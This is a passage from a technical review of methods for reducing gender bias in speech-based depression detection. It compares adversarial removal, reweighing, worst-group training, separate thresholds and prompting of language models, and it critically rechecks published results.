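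Linear erasure can also leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. In Orgad and Belinkov's experiments, a language model predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The share of an occupation's members that the model identified correctly typically differed by 0.136 between women and men. INLP reduced this gap only to 0.131.

### Can a network remove information at all?

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many networks can't. Their theorem concerns mutual information,

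I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the attribute A. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, different inputs always produce different representations. Someone with unlimited computing power could work back from Z to the input, so I(Z; A) equals I(X; A), where X is the input. The network has removed nothing.

This applies to networks that use certain smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, between layers, but not to those that add random noise, round their numbers coarsely, or use the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. Cerrato and colleagues also treat layers that shorten the list of numbers as one-to-one, but such layers aren't always one-to-one. For example, a layer whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output.

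The theorem is also little help in predicting what a real probe could recover. Encryption is one-to-one too, but an encrypted message is unreadable without the key. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute may be harder for classifiers to predict from Z even when the mutual information is unchanged.

They therefore tested eight methods, including an adversarial one, on six datasets. They used software that automatically searches for the best classifier and settings, rather than a few hand-picked probes, and ran it about 110,000 times. They conclude that methods without random noise or coarse rounding have serious problems removing sensitive information. The X-ray results indicate that noise protects an attribute only if nobody can run the encoder many times on the same person.

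### Recent speech models

Gender is one of the easiest attributes to recover from a speech model. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) cite an earlier analysis in which a linear classifier identified gender from standard speaker representations with over 99.8% accuracy. They trained their own model to tell speakers apart, using recordings of 8,967 people and adversaries for gender, age and accent.

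At λ = 1, a linear probe identified gender with 85.4% accuracy and a neural network with 77.7%. At λ = 5, these figures fell to 67.5% and 70.0%. The model's AUROC for detecting whether two recordings came from the same speaker also fell, from 0.83 at λ = 0.2 to 0.62 at λ = 5.

It is hard to tell how much gender information remained, because 80% of the speakers were men. A probe with 70% accuracy may classify 70% of women and 70% of men correctly, which would be substantial leakage. But a probe that ignores the representation and randomly predicts "man" five times out of six would also be 70% accurate. Balanced accuracy would distinguish the two. The results for λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 are identical to the ordinary model's validation and test results, which suggests a copying error.

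Leakage also depends on what an attacker can see. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) studied systems in which participants train a shared model by sending updates to its weights instead of their recordings. From these updates, attackers guessed speakers' gender with only 46% to 64% accuracy, but reached 80% to 100% for age and accent. A representation is a much more direct source of information about a voice than a weight update.

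### Tests of depression models

Kim and colleagues relied on t-SNE plots and did not train a probe for gender. A probe would have been informative because they used WavLM, one of the models that Olijslager and colleagues describe as preserving demographic cues.

A probe could probably recover gender from the combined representation in Qureshi and colleagues' network whatever the adversary did, because the network has separate branches for women and men. A probe would test the adversary only if it were applied to the shared network's output.

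The closest tests in other depression models, in Wang and colleagues' work and in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, concern the speaker's identity, so they don't show how much information about gender was left.

DAIC-WOZ alone is too small for a good test. With its 47 test interviews, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so a probe would need to reach about 65% to be clearly better than guessing. A test this small could easily miss leakage like the 58.5% accuracy that Elazar and Goldberg found for gender.

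A probe for gender doesn't need depression labels, so researchers could run any speech with known speaker gender through the frozen encoder, including public collections with thousands of speakers. With the 1,121 test speakers that Olijslager and colleagues used, the standard error of the balanced accuracy would be about 2 percentage points.

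## Are the proxies of gender removed too, and should they be?

A representation with no information about gender would contain no proxies for it. Adversarial training seldom removes all of that information, and the weak proxies that remain can together still reveal gender. Removing every proxy would also be a mistake wherever depression is more common among women, because an accurate measure of depression is then a proxy for gender. It would be better for a model to ignore vocal anatomy but still respond to symptoms, but an adversary can't distinguish between the two.

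### Four claims about one patient

People who say that a model ignores gender may mean any of four things:

- The model doesn't receive gender as an input.
- Nobody can predict gender from the representation, Z.
- The predictions have the same distribution for women and men.
- A person's prediction would stay the same if only their gender changed.

Suppose Anna, whose true PHQ-8 score is 12, visits the invented clinic, where scores average 8 for women and 6 for men. The table shows what four models predict for her and for a man with the same symptoms. All four can measure symptoms perfectly.

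| Model | Anna | Man with the same symptoms | Gender not an input | Gender not readable from Z | Same distribution | Same prediction if only gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the length of pauses | 12 | 12 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Receives gender, and judges whether pitch varies less than is typical for that gender | 12 | 12 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Encoder detects gender from the voice, lowers women's scores by 1 and raises men's by 1 | 11 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
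| Final network makes the same adjustment | 11 | 13 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The model that uses pauses gives Anna the same score as a man with the same symptoms, though its predictions are still higher for women on average because the women at this clinic are more depressed. The model whose encoder adjusts the scores satisfies the other three claims, but it gives Anna a lower score because she is a woman.

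If Z contains no information about gender, predictions based only on Z have the same distribution for women and men. This is the only case where one of the claims implies another.

An adversary on the representation Z tries to make gender unreadable from it. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that the usual worry is instead that two patients with similar physiology might get different predictions. Making gender unreadable can itself cause such differences.

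### Why small traces matter

If Z has exactly the same distribution for women and men, so does anything computed from Z. That includes any estimate of pitch, vocal tract resonances, mentions of a husband or any combination of these, so researchers wouldn't need a list of proxies.

The conflict also applies to severity. Women at the clinic have higher scores on average, so a representation that measured depression perfectly would contain some information about gender, which exact independence does not allow. The conflict gets worse when a model predicts several conditions. In a simulation by Petersen and colleagues, a patient's group could be predicted more accurately from the diagnoses alone as the number of conditions grew.

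Approximate independence doesn't disable every proxy, because features that weakly predict gender on their own can predict it better together. Suppose that Z contains 50 features, and that the average woman differs from the average man by a fifth of a standard deviation on each. If the features vary independently within each gender, a classifier can identify gender correctly 54% of the time from one feature and 76% of the time from all 50.

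Proxies can also survive within subgroups. For example, a feature might be high for older women and younger men, and low for younger women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, half of the women and half of the men have a high value, so gender can't be inferred from the feature alone, but it can be once the patient's age is known. A model that used this feature might underestimate depression in older women and overestimate it in younger women, even if its average prediction was the same for women and men. Even exact independence allows this if Z doesn't contain age. An adversary that predicted age and gender together could detect the problem, but the DAIC-WOZ training set has only 44 women to divide by age.

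Gender can also remain in the labels. If men report fewer symptoms than equally depressed women, any trace of gender left in Z helps the model reproduce that difference.

### Proxies in clinical notes

Doctors' and nurses' notes show how hard it is to list the proxies, because researchers can delete individual words and test whether the remaining text still reveals gender. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, deleted 20 obviously gendered words, such as pronouns, from about 1,300 medical documents, then trained a language model to predict the patient's gender. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

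After one pass through the training data, the score was −0.06, compared with 0.94 when the words were present. After ten passes, it had risen to 0.88. The remaining words still revealed gender, but the model needed more training to learn from them.

Minot and colleagues also tried a more thorough method on the records of intensive-care patients. They ranked every word by how much its use differed between notes about women and notes about men, then deleted words from the top. The list included "husband" and "daughter" as well as medical terms such as "hysterectomy". Deleting the top 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the total difference, reduced the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The score reached zero only after they deleted words accounting for nearly 80% of the difference.

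For six of ten common diagnoses, accuracy hardly fell until that point. The exception was urinary tract infection, which the model could no longer predict at all after heavy trimming. It was the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients. The model may have been using gender to predict it, or the deleted words may have described the infection. The original model already predicted this condition poorly, scoring about 0.2, so there was little accuracy to lose.

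Race can also be predicted from clinical notes that don't state it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. Their best models could still distinguish Black from White patients, with AUROCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes reduced the AUROC only to 0.73.

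Some of the clues to race were medically relevant, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others may reflect unequal care. Mentions of bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, which could mean that nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. If so, deleting the words would hide race, but it would also remove useful information about White patients without helping Black patients whose bruises were not recorded.

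Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from the redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. A doctor checking such a model's reasoning would therefore probably not notice that it was using race.

A simulation showed how a model could use these clues to race. The researchers took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, assigned half of the patients an invented condition, and made up treatment decisions that favoured White patients. A simple model learned to predict these decisions from the redacted notes, without being given anyone's race. When eligible Black patients were 10 percentage points less likely than eligible White patients to receive treatment in the training data, the model was 3 points less likely to recommend it for them. A 30-point gap in the data produced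 a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations, so the model reproduced about a third of the bias in both cases.

### Depression in disguised voices

In *Analysis of gender and identity issues in depression detection on de-identified speech*, Lopez-Otero and Docio-Fernandez (2021) converted recordings to sound like other speakers before a model received them. Conversions that kept the speaker's gender gave the best compromise between hiding identity and estimating depression.

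This could mean that the depression model relied on gender. But turning a woman's voice into a man's also changes it more than turning it into another woman's, so it may damage more of the signs of depression, which would also explain the result.

Newer work suggests that depression detectors can tolerate large changes to the voice. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among five ways of disguising a voice, including shifting its pitch, altering its resonances and having a synthetic voice read out the transcript. They tested it on 14 clinical tasks, three of which involved depression. The depression recordings came from 52 Chinese speakers and from 118 people in an Italian dataset, who were interviewed or read aloud.

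The system hid speakers' identities well enough to meet a preset standard in all 14 tasks, while the best single method met it in only eight. The system's balanced accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The comparison favours the new system, which kept adjusting its method in response to test results.

The best way to disguise a speaker's voice depended on the task. In the Italian reading task, having a synthetic voice read the transcript made depression much harder to detect. Everyone read the same text, so the words couldn't help identify depression, and the synthetic voice replaced each speaker's own rhythm and tone. In *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025), a model detected suicide risk about as accurately from speech disguised with a combination of methods as from the original speech.

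These results suggest that a model can detect mental illness without the exact pitch and resonances of the original voice. They don't show that gender had disappeared, because Cui and colleagues tested whether software could still match a recording to its speaker, not whether it could tell women from men. A speaker who mentions "my husband" may also reveal her gender however her voice is altered.

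Hiding attributes other than gender has reduced accuracy more. *On the effects of obfuscating speaker attributes in privacy-aware depression detection* (Esposito, 2024) reports that using an adversary to hide speakers' age or education greatly reduced a depression detector's accuracy, especially when the detector used text. Age and education influence how people talk, and they may also predict who is depressed in a particular dataset. The detector may have lost real signs of depression, a shortcut specific to the dataset, or both.

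### How gender affects a PHQ-8 score

Whether a proxy should go depends on why it is related to gender. Gender can influence a recording and its PHQ-8 label in at least three ways:

| Influence | Effect on depression | Effect on speech | Effect on PHQ-8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and life circumstances | Direct | Through depression | Through depression |
| Anatomy of the voice | None | Direct | None |
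| Reporting habits | None | Possible, if people also hide distress in the interview | Direct |

*Gender-Sensitive Depression Scales*, a review of questionnaires designed for men, describes how sex hormones act on brain systems that regulate mood, and how culture affects the way people interpret and report distress.

An ideal model would reflect real gender differences in depression, ignore vocal anatomy and correct for reporting habits. An adversary can't separate these three influences because it only detects whether a feature helps predict gender.

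The two-point gap at the invented clinic could mean that men really are less depressed, or that they are just as depressed as women but report scores two points too low. In both cases, the questionnaire scores average 8 for women and 6 for men. The table shows each model's average error relative to people's actual severity, assuming the ordinary model predicts the questionnaire scores perfectly.

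| Explanation | Actual average, women and men | Ordinary model's error, women and men | Error under marginal invariance, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men are less depressed | 8 and 6 | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 |
| Men under-report by two points | 8 and 8 | 0 and −2 | −1 and −1 |

If men really are less depressed, marginal invariance creates a bias. If they instead under-report their symptoms, it removes a bias, although the model then underestimates everyone's severity by a point. Adversarial training produces the same predictions in both cases because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

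Class-conditional invariance has the opposite weakness. It uses the questionnaire score as the truth, so it allows the ordinary model's predictions whether men are less depressed or under-report their symptoms. Those predictions are right in the first case but underestimate men's severity by two points in the second.

Some researchers have tried to separate the influences with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Hu and colleagues draw a direct arrow from gender to depression and define its effect as bias. But that arrow combines real gender differences in depression with differences in how people report it, and only the reporting differences are errors in the labels.

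Petersen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medical imaging. A person's sex at birth affects the shape of their torso, the size of their organs and sometimes how a disease appears, so there is no obvious answer to what a woman's chest X-ray would look like "if only her sex changed". Researchers could design a model to exclude some of these effects and keep others, but they would need a correct causal diagram and usually data on every variable in it. Petersen and colleagues knew of no medical imaging study that had done this. Doing it in depression research would require a measure of depression that didn't depend on self-report.

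### Do women and men answer the questionnaire alike?

Psychologists test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups by checking its *measurement invariance*. They use all the answers to estimate each person's underlying level of depression, then check whether women and men at the same level give the same answers to each question on average. Most of the evidence concerns the PHQ-9.

The largest of these studies, *Measurement invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 across males and females* (Saunders, Moinian and colleagues, 2023), found almost no difference among 165,872 people assessed by psychological treatment services in London. Requiring each question to have the same baseline for women and men worsened the fit of the statistical model by 0.006, below the usual limit of 0.01. A comparison of 46,249 men with women of similar age, ethnicity and employment status gave a similar result.

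Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. A Peruvian study, *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, found no important difference between women and men, and cites similar results from American students and Spanish primary care patients. It cites one exception, a Dutch study of patients at high risk of depression, in which poor sleep was more closely tied to depression in women and loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men.

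A small difference in one or two questions could hardly explain the 1.84-point gap between women and men in the DAIC-WOZ training interviews.

However, these tests only find questions that work differently from the rest of the questionnaire. If men gave lower answers to every question by a similar proportion, their answers would look exactly like those of less depressed people, and the questionnaire would pass. *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a Norwegian study of psychiatric outpatients, found that the questions worked alike for women and men but that women's estimated depression was higher. The women may have been more depressed, or the men may have played down all their symptoms.

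The evidence that men under-report is mostly indirect. *A Hypothesis of Gender Differences in Self-Reporting Symptom of Depression* proposes that women report mild and moderate depression more often, while men more often report severe depression and suicide. It starts from men's higher rates of suicide and addiction, which seem hard to reconcile with their lower rates of depression. Other differences between women and men could also explain that pattern.

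In an experiment by Franco, Moorthy and Abrahamsson (2025), a representative sample of Americans read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression. Men were less likely than women to recognise depression, especially when it was mild. They were also less likely to say they would seek help for themselves, although they thought others in the same situation should. But the PHQ-8 asks how often people have had each symptom, not whether they think they are depressed, so a man could answer every question accurately without recognising his depression.

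Reluctance to seek help might also affect who appears in a dataset. In Saunders and colleagues' sample, women outnumbered men two to one, but their average PHQ-9 scores were almost the same (14.67 for women and 14.58 for men). A depression dataset recruited through clinics could therefore have a much smaller gap in scores between women and men than one recruited from the general population, even if both groups answered honestly.

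The choice of questions also affects how men's and women's depression scores compare. *Gender Differences in Depression in the General Population of Indonesia* found only a few differences after adjusting for participants' other characteristics. Women more often reported crying, being unable to "get going" and feeling that people were unfriendly. The PHQ-8 doesn't ask about crying, so it avoids one question that men may be especially reluctant to answer honestly.

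The individual PHQ-8 questions seem to work nearly the same way for women and men, which makes the PHQ-8 a reasonable training label. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap in total scores comes from men under-reporting their symptoms in general. This weakens the case for forcing women's and men's average scores to match, which helps only if under-reporting explains much of the gap.

### Is removing gender the right aim?

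The argument for removing proxies is that a model can misuse only the information it has. Studies of chest X-rays found that networks could recognise a patient's race although doctors couldn't, and that networks trained only to detect disease also encoded demographic information. A model might use that information to repeat unfair patterns in old data. Adam and colleagues showed this happening in a simulation, and the guesses of physicians in their study suggest that human checks wouldn't catch it. Yang, Lin and colleagues list features irrelevant to health among the sources of bias in medical AI.

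Petersen and colleagues reply that encoding an attribute is different from using it, and that signs of disease alone can reveal a patient's group. They conclude that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Parikh and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

They argue in part that removal is stricter than necessary. A clinic that wants equal error rates at one cut-off doesn't need women and men to have identical distributions of scores. Identical distributions can also hide real differences in how hard people are to assess. For example, if background noise made men's recordings less informative, a good model would make less confident predictions for men. An encoder that had to give both groups the same distribution couldn't reflect that difference.

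Petersen and colleagues also suggest that encoding gender could have advantages. Even if a dataset has only two gender labels, a network can learn the relevant physical characteristics on a continuous scale, which might help it assess people who fit neither label, including nonbinary people. Petersen and colleagues call this an idealised view, and it is uncertain whether networks learn such representations in practice. Encouragingly, a network trained to detect disease in X-rays encoded much less demographic information than one trained to predict demographics.

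The critics' own results partly support removing demographic information. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, all the ordinary models encoded more of it than accurate predictions required, and class-conditional invariance removed some of this excess with little downside. They therefore recommend keeping only as much demographic information as a model needs to be accurate and fair. They also accept that marginal invariance may be reasonable when a condition is about equally common in each group, or when a new population has no labels to learn from.

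X-ray tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence for removal when a model moves to a new hospital. The critics' theoretical objections don't cancel that evidence, since an imperfect method can still improve an imperfect model. But the adversary in those tests probably helped by weakening the link between demographics and predictions, and its success doesn't show that complete removal would have worked better.

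For depression, critics of complete removal have the stronger case, because depression is more common among women in most populations. But supporters are right that a model shouldn't change its estimate because a voice is deep or high. Researchers could test for this by shifting the pitch and resonances of a woman's recording towards those of a typical man without changing her words or pauses. If her predicted PHQ-8 score changed, the model might be responding to her vocal anatomy. The editing itself could also change the score, so they would need to compare the result with that of an equally large edit that still left her sounding like a woman.

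## Do other ways of reducing gender bias work better?

Some other methods probably work better, but nobody appears to have compared them with a gender adversary on recordings of depressed people. In a large comparison of methods for speech emotion recognition, adversarial training more than doubled the gap in detection rates between women and men, while giving more weight to under-represented groups narrowed it. Studies of depression have tested several alternatives but did not include an adversary for comparison. On DAIC-WOZ, the differences between methods often depend on the results for a few people.

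Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, divide the methods into those that act before, during and after training.

### Changing the training data

Sub-sampling balances the data by discarding recordings, which cost Bailey and Plumbley nearly half of the DAIC-WOZ training interviews.

Feature mixing creates artificial examples of the rarer group instead. Cheong, Spitale and Gunes (2024), in *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching*, developed a version called MixFeat for predicting people's mood after coaching sessions, using datasets of 11 to 29 participants. It takes two people from the same group, with features A and B, and calculates

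new example = λA + (1 − λ)B

Here λ is a random mixing weight, not the adversarial weight. If two depressed men pause for 2 and 3 seconds on average and λ is 0.4, the artificial example has an average pause of 2.6 seconds. The new examples lie between existing ones, so they can't supply signs of depression that no real man in the dataset showed. In the paper, λ is drawn from a Beta(0, 1) distribution, which is undefined. As the first parameter approaches zero, so does λ, and the artificial examples become copies of real ones. The software presumably used other values.

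Reweighing keeps every recording but changes how much each one counts. The weight for a combination of gender and diagnosis is

(share with that gender × share with that diagnosis) / share with both

In the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, this gives:

| | Interviews | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women | 17 | 0.75 | 12.7 |
| Other women | 27 | 1.16 | 31.3 |
| Depressed men | 14 | 1.30 | 18.3 |
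| Other men | 49 | 0.91 | 44.7 |

Depressed people now make up 29% of the weighted total for each gender, so gender alone no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. The unequal weights waste very little data. By a standard formula, the weighted set is equivalent to about 104 equally weighted interviews, whereas Bailey and Plumbley kept 56.

With reweighing, Z can still contain pitch, but training no longer rewards the model for using pitch to guess gender. The model still uses symptoms, so women with more symptoms still get higher predictions. Where women are more often depressed, the model will somewhat underestimate their risk when a recording is ambiguous, because it has learned the same base rate for both genders. To use reweighing for severity estimation, researchers would have to group PHQ-8 scores into bands, because so few people have each score.

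*Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) tested reweighing on models that predict postpartum depression, using the records of 573,634 American women covered by Medicaid. The protected attribute was race. White women were about twice as likely as Black women to have a recorded diagnosis, which may partly reflect unequal access to care. In one model, reweighing moved the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.31 to 0.79, where 1 means equality, and shrank the gap in detection rates from 19 percentage points to 2. Deleting race from the inputs moved the ratio only to 0.61 and left a gap of 5 points.

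### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the model does poorly on one group. Worst-group training instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested worst-group training on a language model they fine-tuned on DAIC-WOZ transcripts. The ordinary version detected 39% of depressed men and 53% of depressed women. The worst-group version, with balanced data, detected 73% and 82%, reducing the gap from 14 points to 8.

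Much of that increase came from flagging more people. The published scores imply that false alarms rose from 5% to 32% among men and from 8% to 35% among women. Balanced accuracy rose from 67% to 70% for men and stayed at about 73% for women. The balancing alone could have caused much of this change, because it made depression far more common in the training data. A different version, which penalized the difference between the groups' losses, narrowed the detection gap to 4 points, but its balanced accuracy was only 56% for men and 59% for women.

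Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025), in *U-Fair*, train a network on audio, video measurements and transcripts to predict the answer to each PHQ-8 question. Each question's loss has its own learned weight, with separate weights for women and men:

loss = average over genders of Σ (L / σ² + log σ)

Here L is the loss on one question for one gender, and σ measures how hard that question is to predict. A large σ reduces the influence of a difficult question, while the log σ term stops the network from making every σ very large. For women in DAIC-WOZ, the weight 1/σ² was 1.50 for loss of interest and 0.62 for sleep problems.

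This can work against fairness. If the network predicts men's answers to a question badly, those errors count for less, which is the opposite of worst-group training. The weight for tiredness, for example, was 0.82 for women and 0.68 for men.

The table compares four ways of training the network. The ratios divide the women's rate by the men's, so 1 is ideal.

| Dataset | Training | F1 | Ratio of positive rates | Ratio of detection rates |
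|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Single task | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Eight questions, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Eight questions, learned weights | 0.29 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| DAIC-WOZ | U-Fair (weights by gender) | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| E-DAIC | Single task | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| E-DAIC | Eight questions, equal weights | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| E-DAIC | Eight questions, learned weights | 0.27 | 3.86 | 2.31 |
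| E-DAIC | U-Fair (weights by gender) | 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

U-Fair improved on learned weights that ignore gender, but it did not clearly improve on equal weights. Compared with equal weights, it came closer to equal positive rates across genders on DAIC-WOZ but further from equal detection rates. The reverse was true on E-DAIC.

Some of the DAIC-WOZ figures also conflict. U-Fair's recall was 60% and its average recall over both classes was 63%, so it must have correctly classified 66% of the people without depression. Its accuracy should then be between 60% and 66%, but the published figure is 80%.

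### A direct comparison with adversarial training

Lin and colleagues compared 13 methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, two of them adversarial. They used the datasets MSP-Podcast, which contains 324 hours of natural speech from podcasts, and CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences with different emotions.

To create a strong bias, they removed training clips until each emotion was 20 times as common in one gender as in the other. In MSP-Podcast, for example, they kept 3,357 angry clips by men and 167 by women, but 2,051 sad clips by women and 102 by men. They left the test clips unchanged.

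The table gives results for the speech model WavLM. The detection gap summarises how much the detection rates for each emotion differ between women and men, and the parity gap does the same for the rates of positive predictions. On both measures, a smaller gap is fairer.

| Method | MSP-Podcast: F1 | Detection gap | Parity gap | CREMA-D: F1 | Detection gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
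| None | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| One adversary | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Three adversaries | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on gaps in error rates | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Sub-sampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Reweighing | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| GADRO | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

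The adversaries brought the models much closer to demographic parity but made detection rates far more unequal. The results with a second speech model, XLSR, were similar.

Lin and colleagues recommend reweighing and GADRO, a form of worst-group training that gives extra weight to small groups. On MSP-Podcast, reweighing reduced the detection gap to 0.08, the same as in a model trained on balanced data. Lin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37. GADRO preserved more accuracy on this dataset but reduced the gap less.

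The penalty on error rates had little effect. Each training batch had only 32 clips, so it often contained no example of a given emotion from the rarer gender, which left no error rates to compare. A depression model trained in small batches would have the same problem with depressed men. Methods that used no gender labels did little better, with detection gaps of at least 0.18 on MSP-Podcast.

Lin and colleagues suggest that adversaries performed poorly because emotions often occur together, and removing gender disrupted the relationships between them. The extreme bias in the training data is a simpler explanation. When nearly all the angry clips come from men, an encoder can remove gender only by also removing information about emotion. In the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, depression is only about 1.7 times as common among women as among men, so an adversary should remove less information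 about depression.

The test may also have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. The paper describes the speech model as frozen, but also describes adversarial training as updating it. If the model stayed frozen, the adversary could hardly have changed the information in the representation.

### Separate thresholds for women and men

A clinic can also leave the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, compared five methods on four datasets of questionnaires and health records. The smallest dataset covered 911 American adolescents and the largest 461,033 people in the UK Biobank. In three of the datasets, ordinary models detected a significantly larger share of the depressed women than of the depressed men. The gap was 11 percentage points in the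 UK Biobank, 17 in an American health survey and 41 among the adolescents.

Their own method keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 for the better-served group. For the other group, it chooses the threshold at which the model finds the same share of depressed people as it does in the whole training population. If the model finds too few depressed men, the method lowers the threshold for men, which also wrongly flags more men without depression.

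Dang and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute. The attributes included recorded sex, ethnicity and income. They ranked the methods by a score that combined accuracy and equality of detection rates but favoured accuracy. Separate thresholds came first in 18 cases, reweighing in 12, and two other methods in one each. Deleting the protected attribute never came first. Correcting for one attribute often made results less equal for another. The study did not test adversarial training or any other method that changes the training procedure.

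They recommend thresholds for screening in primary care, where missing someone is worse than a false alarm, and reweighing for specialist care, where false alarms use up scarce appointments.

Setting thresholds takes a lot of data. In the adolescent dataset, which had 363 people with depression, every method that reduced the gap between recorded sexes also lost considerable accuracy. The DAIC-WOZ training set has only 14 depressed men, so detecting one more or one fewer changes their detection rate by about 7 percentage points.

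A threshold also doesn't change the PHQ-8 score that a severity model reports. The equivalent correction for severity is to measure the model's average error for each gender and subtract it from new predictions for that gender. If the errors were like those in Qureshi and colleagues' experiment, each average measured on the 35 DAIC-WOZ validation interviews would have a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points, which is at least as large as the shift of about one point that the correction might have to remove.

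### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu and colleagues train two networks together to detect depression from speech. The first receives only the speaker's gender and produces a score, G. The second receives both gender and voice features and produces a score, F. They fit the sum of the two scores to the true labels, and also fit G alone to those labels. They intend the first network to learn the shortcut of predicting depression from gender, so that the second learns the symptoms.

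To work out what gender contributes alone, the method replaces F with a learned constant, ε, that stands for having no recording. The final score is

log s(G + F) − log s(G + ε)

where s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model calculates this for "depressed" and for "not depressed" and chooses the higher.

A network whose only input is gender can produce only two outputs, one for women and one for men. At best, it learns the two base rates. Subtracting its contribution therefore works much like setting separate thresholds for women and men. The final score can still depend on gender, because the other network also receives gender as an input.

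Hu and colleagues tested two voice networks, called STA and NetVLAD, on the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews. Their published scores are enough to work out how many people each version flagged:

| Network | Method | Average F1 | Women flagged, of 24 | Men flagged, of 23 | Depressed women found, of 7 | Depressed men found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | None | 0.626 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| STA | Sub-sampling | 0.593 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
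| STA | Feature mixing | 0.639 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| STA | Subtraction | 0.644 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| NetVLAD | None | 0.776 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| NetVLAD | Sub-sampling | 0.726 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| NetVLAD | Feature mixing | 0.783 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| NetVLAD | Subtraction | 0.804 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

STA lowered the ratio of women's to men's positive rates from 2.635 to 0.719. Women and men in this test set are about equally likely to be depressed, so the method overcorrected and flagged too few women relative to men. It found two more depressed men but two fewer depressed women. The rise in F1 from 0.626 to 0.644 comes from one fewer false alarm.

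The results for NetVLAD are a little better. Subtraction found one more depressed person overall, with the same number of false alarms, but again flagged men more often than women.

Feature mixing did about as well as subtraction. With STA, it found eight depressed people, one more than subtraction, but it also raised two more false alarms. Its ratio of positive rates was 1.369, about as far from equality as 0.719 but in the other direction. With so few people and no repeated runs, the results can't establish which method is better.

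Hu and colleagues criticise adversarial training as unstable and hard to interpret, but they did not include it in their experiments.

### When the assessor is a large language model

A clinic that uses a commercial language model can only choose the model, change its input and adjust its output. It can't reweight the training data or train the model against an adversary.

*Underneath the Numbers* (Spitale, Cheong and Gunes, 2024) reports an early test of gender bias in language models that predict depression. ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three models tested, but LLaMA 2 scored better on group fairness.

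Junias and colleagues gave DAIC-WOZ transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best ones. With one labelled interview as an example, the model identified 74% of depressed men and 81% of depressed women. When they added a list of verbal signs of depression and an instruction to treat people equally regardless of gender and other characteristics, it identified 78% of the men and 81% of the women.

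They report that the difference between women and men was significant only without the ethical instruction, and conclude that the instruction reduced gender bias. But their table gives p-values of 0.070 and 0.088 for the two prompts without the instruction, which are above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The 4-point improvement for men is about the size of its standard error over 20 trials.

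Their fairness measure leaves out false alarms, which were more unequal between men and women. Judging by the scores, among people without depression, the model wrongly flagged about 36% of men and 23% of women. With the ethical instruction, the figures were about 38% and 27%.

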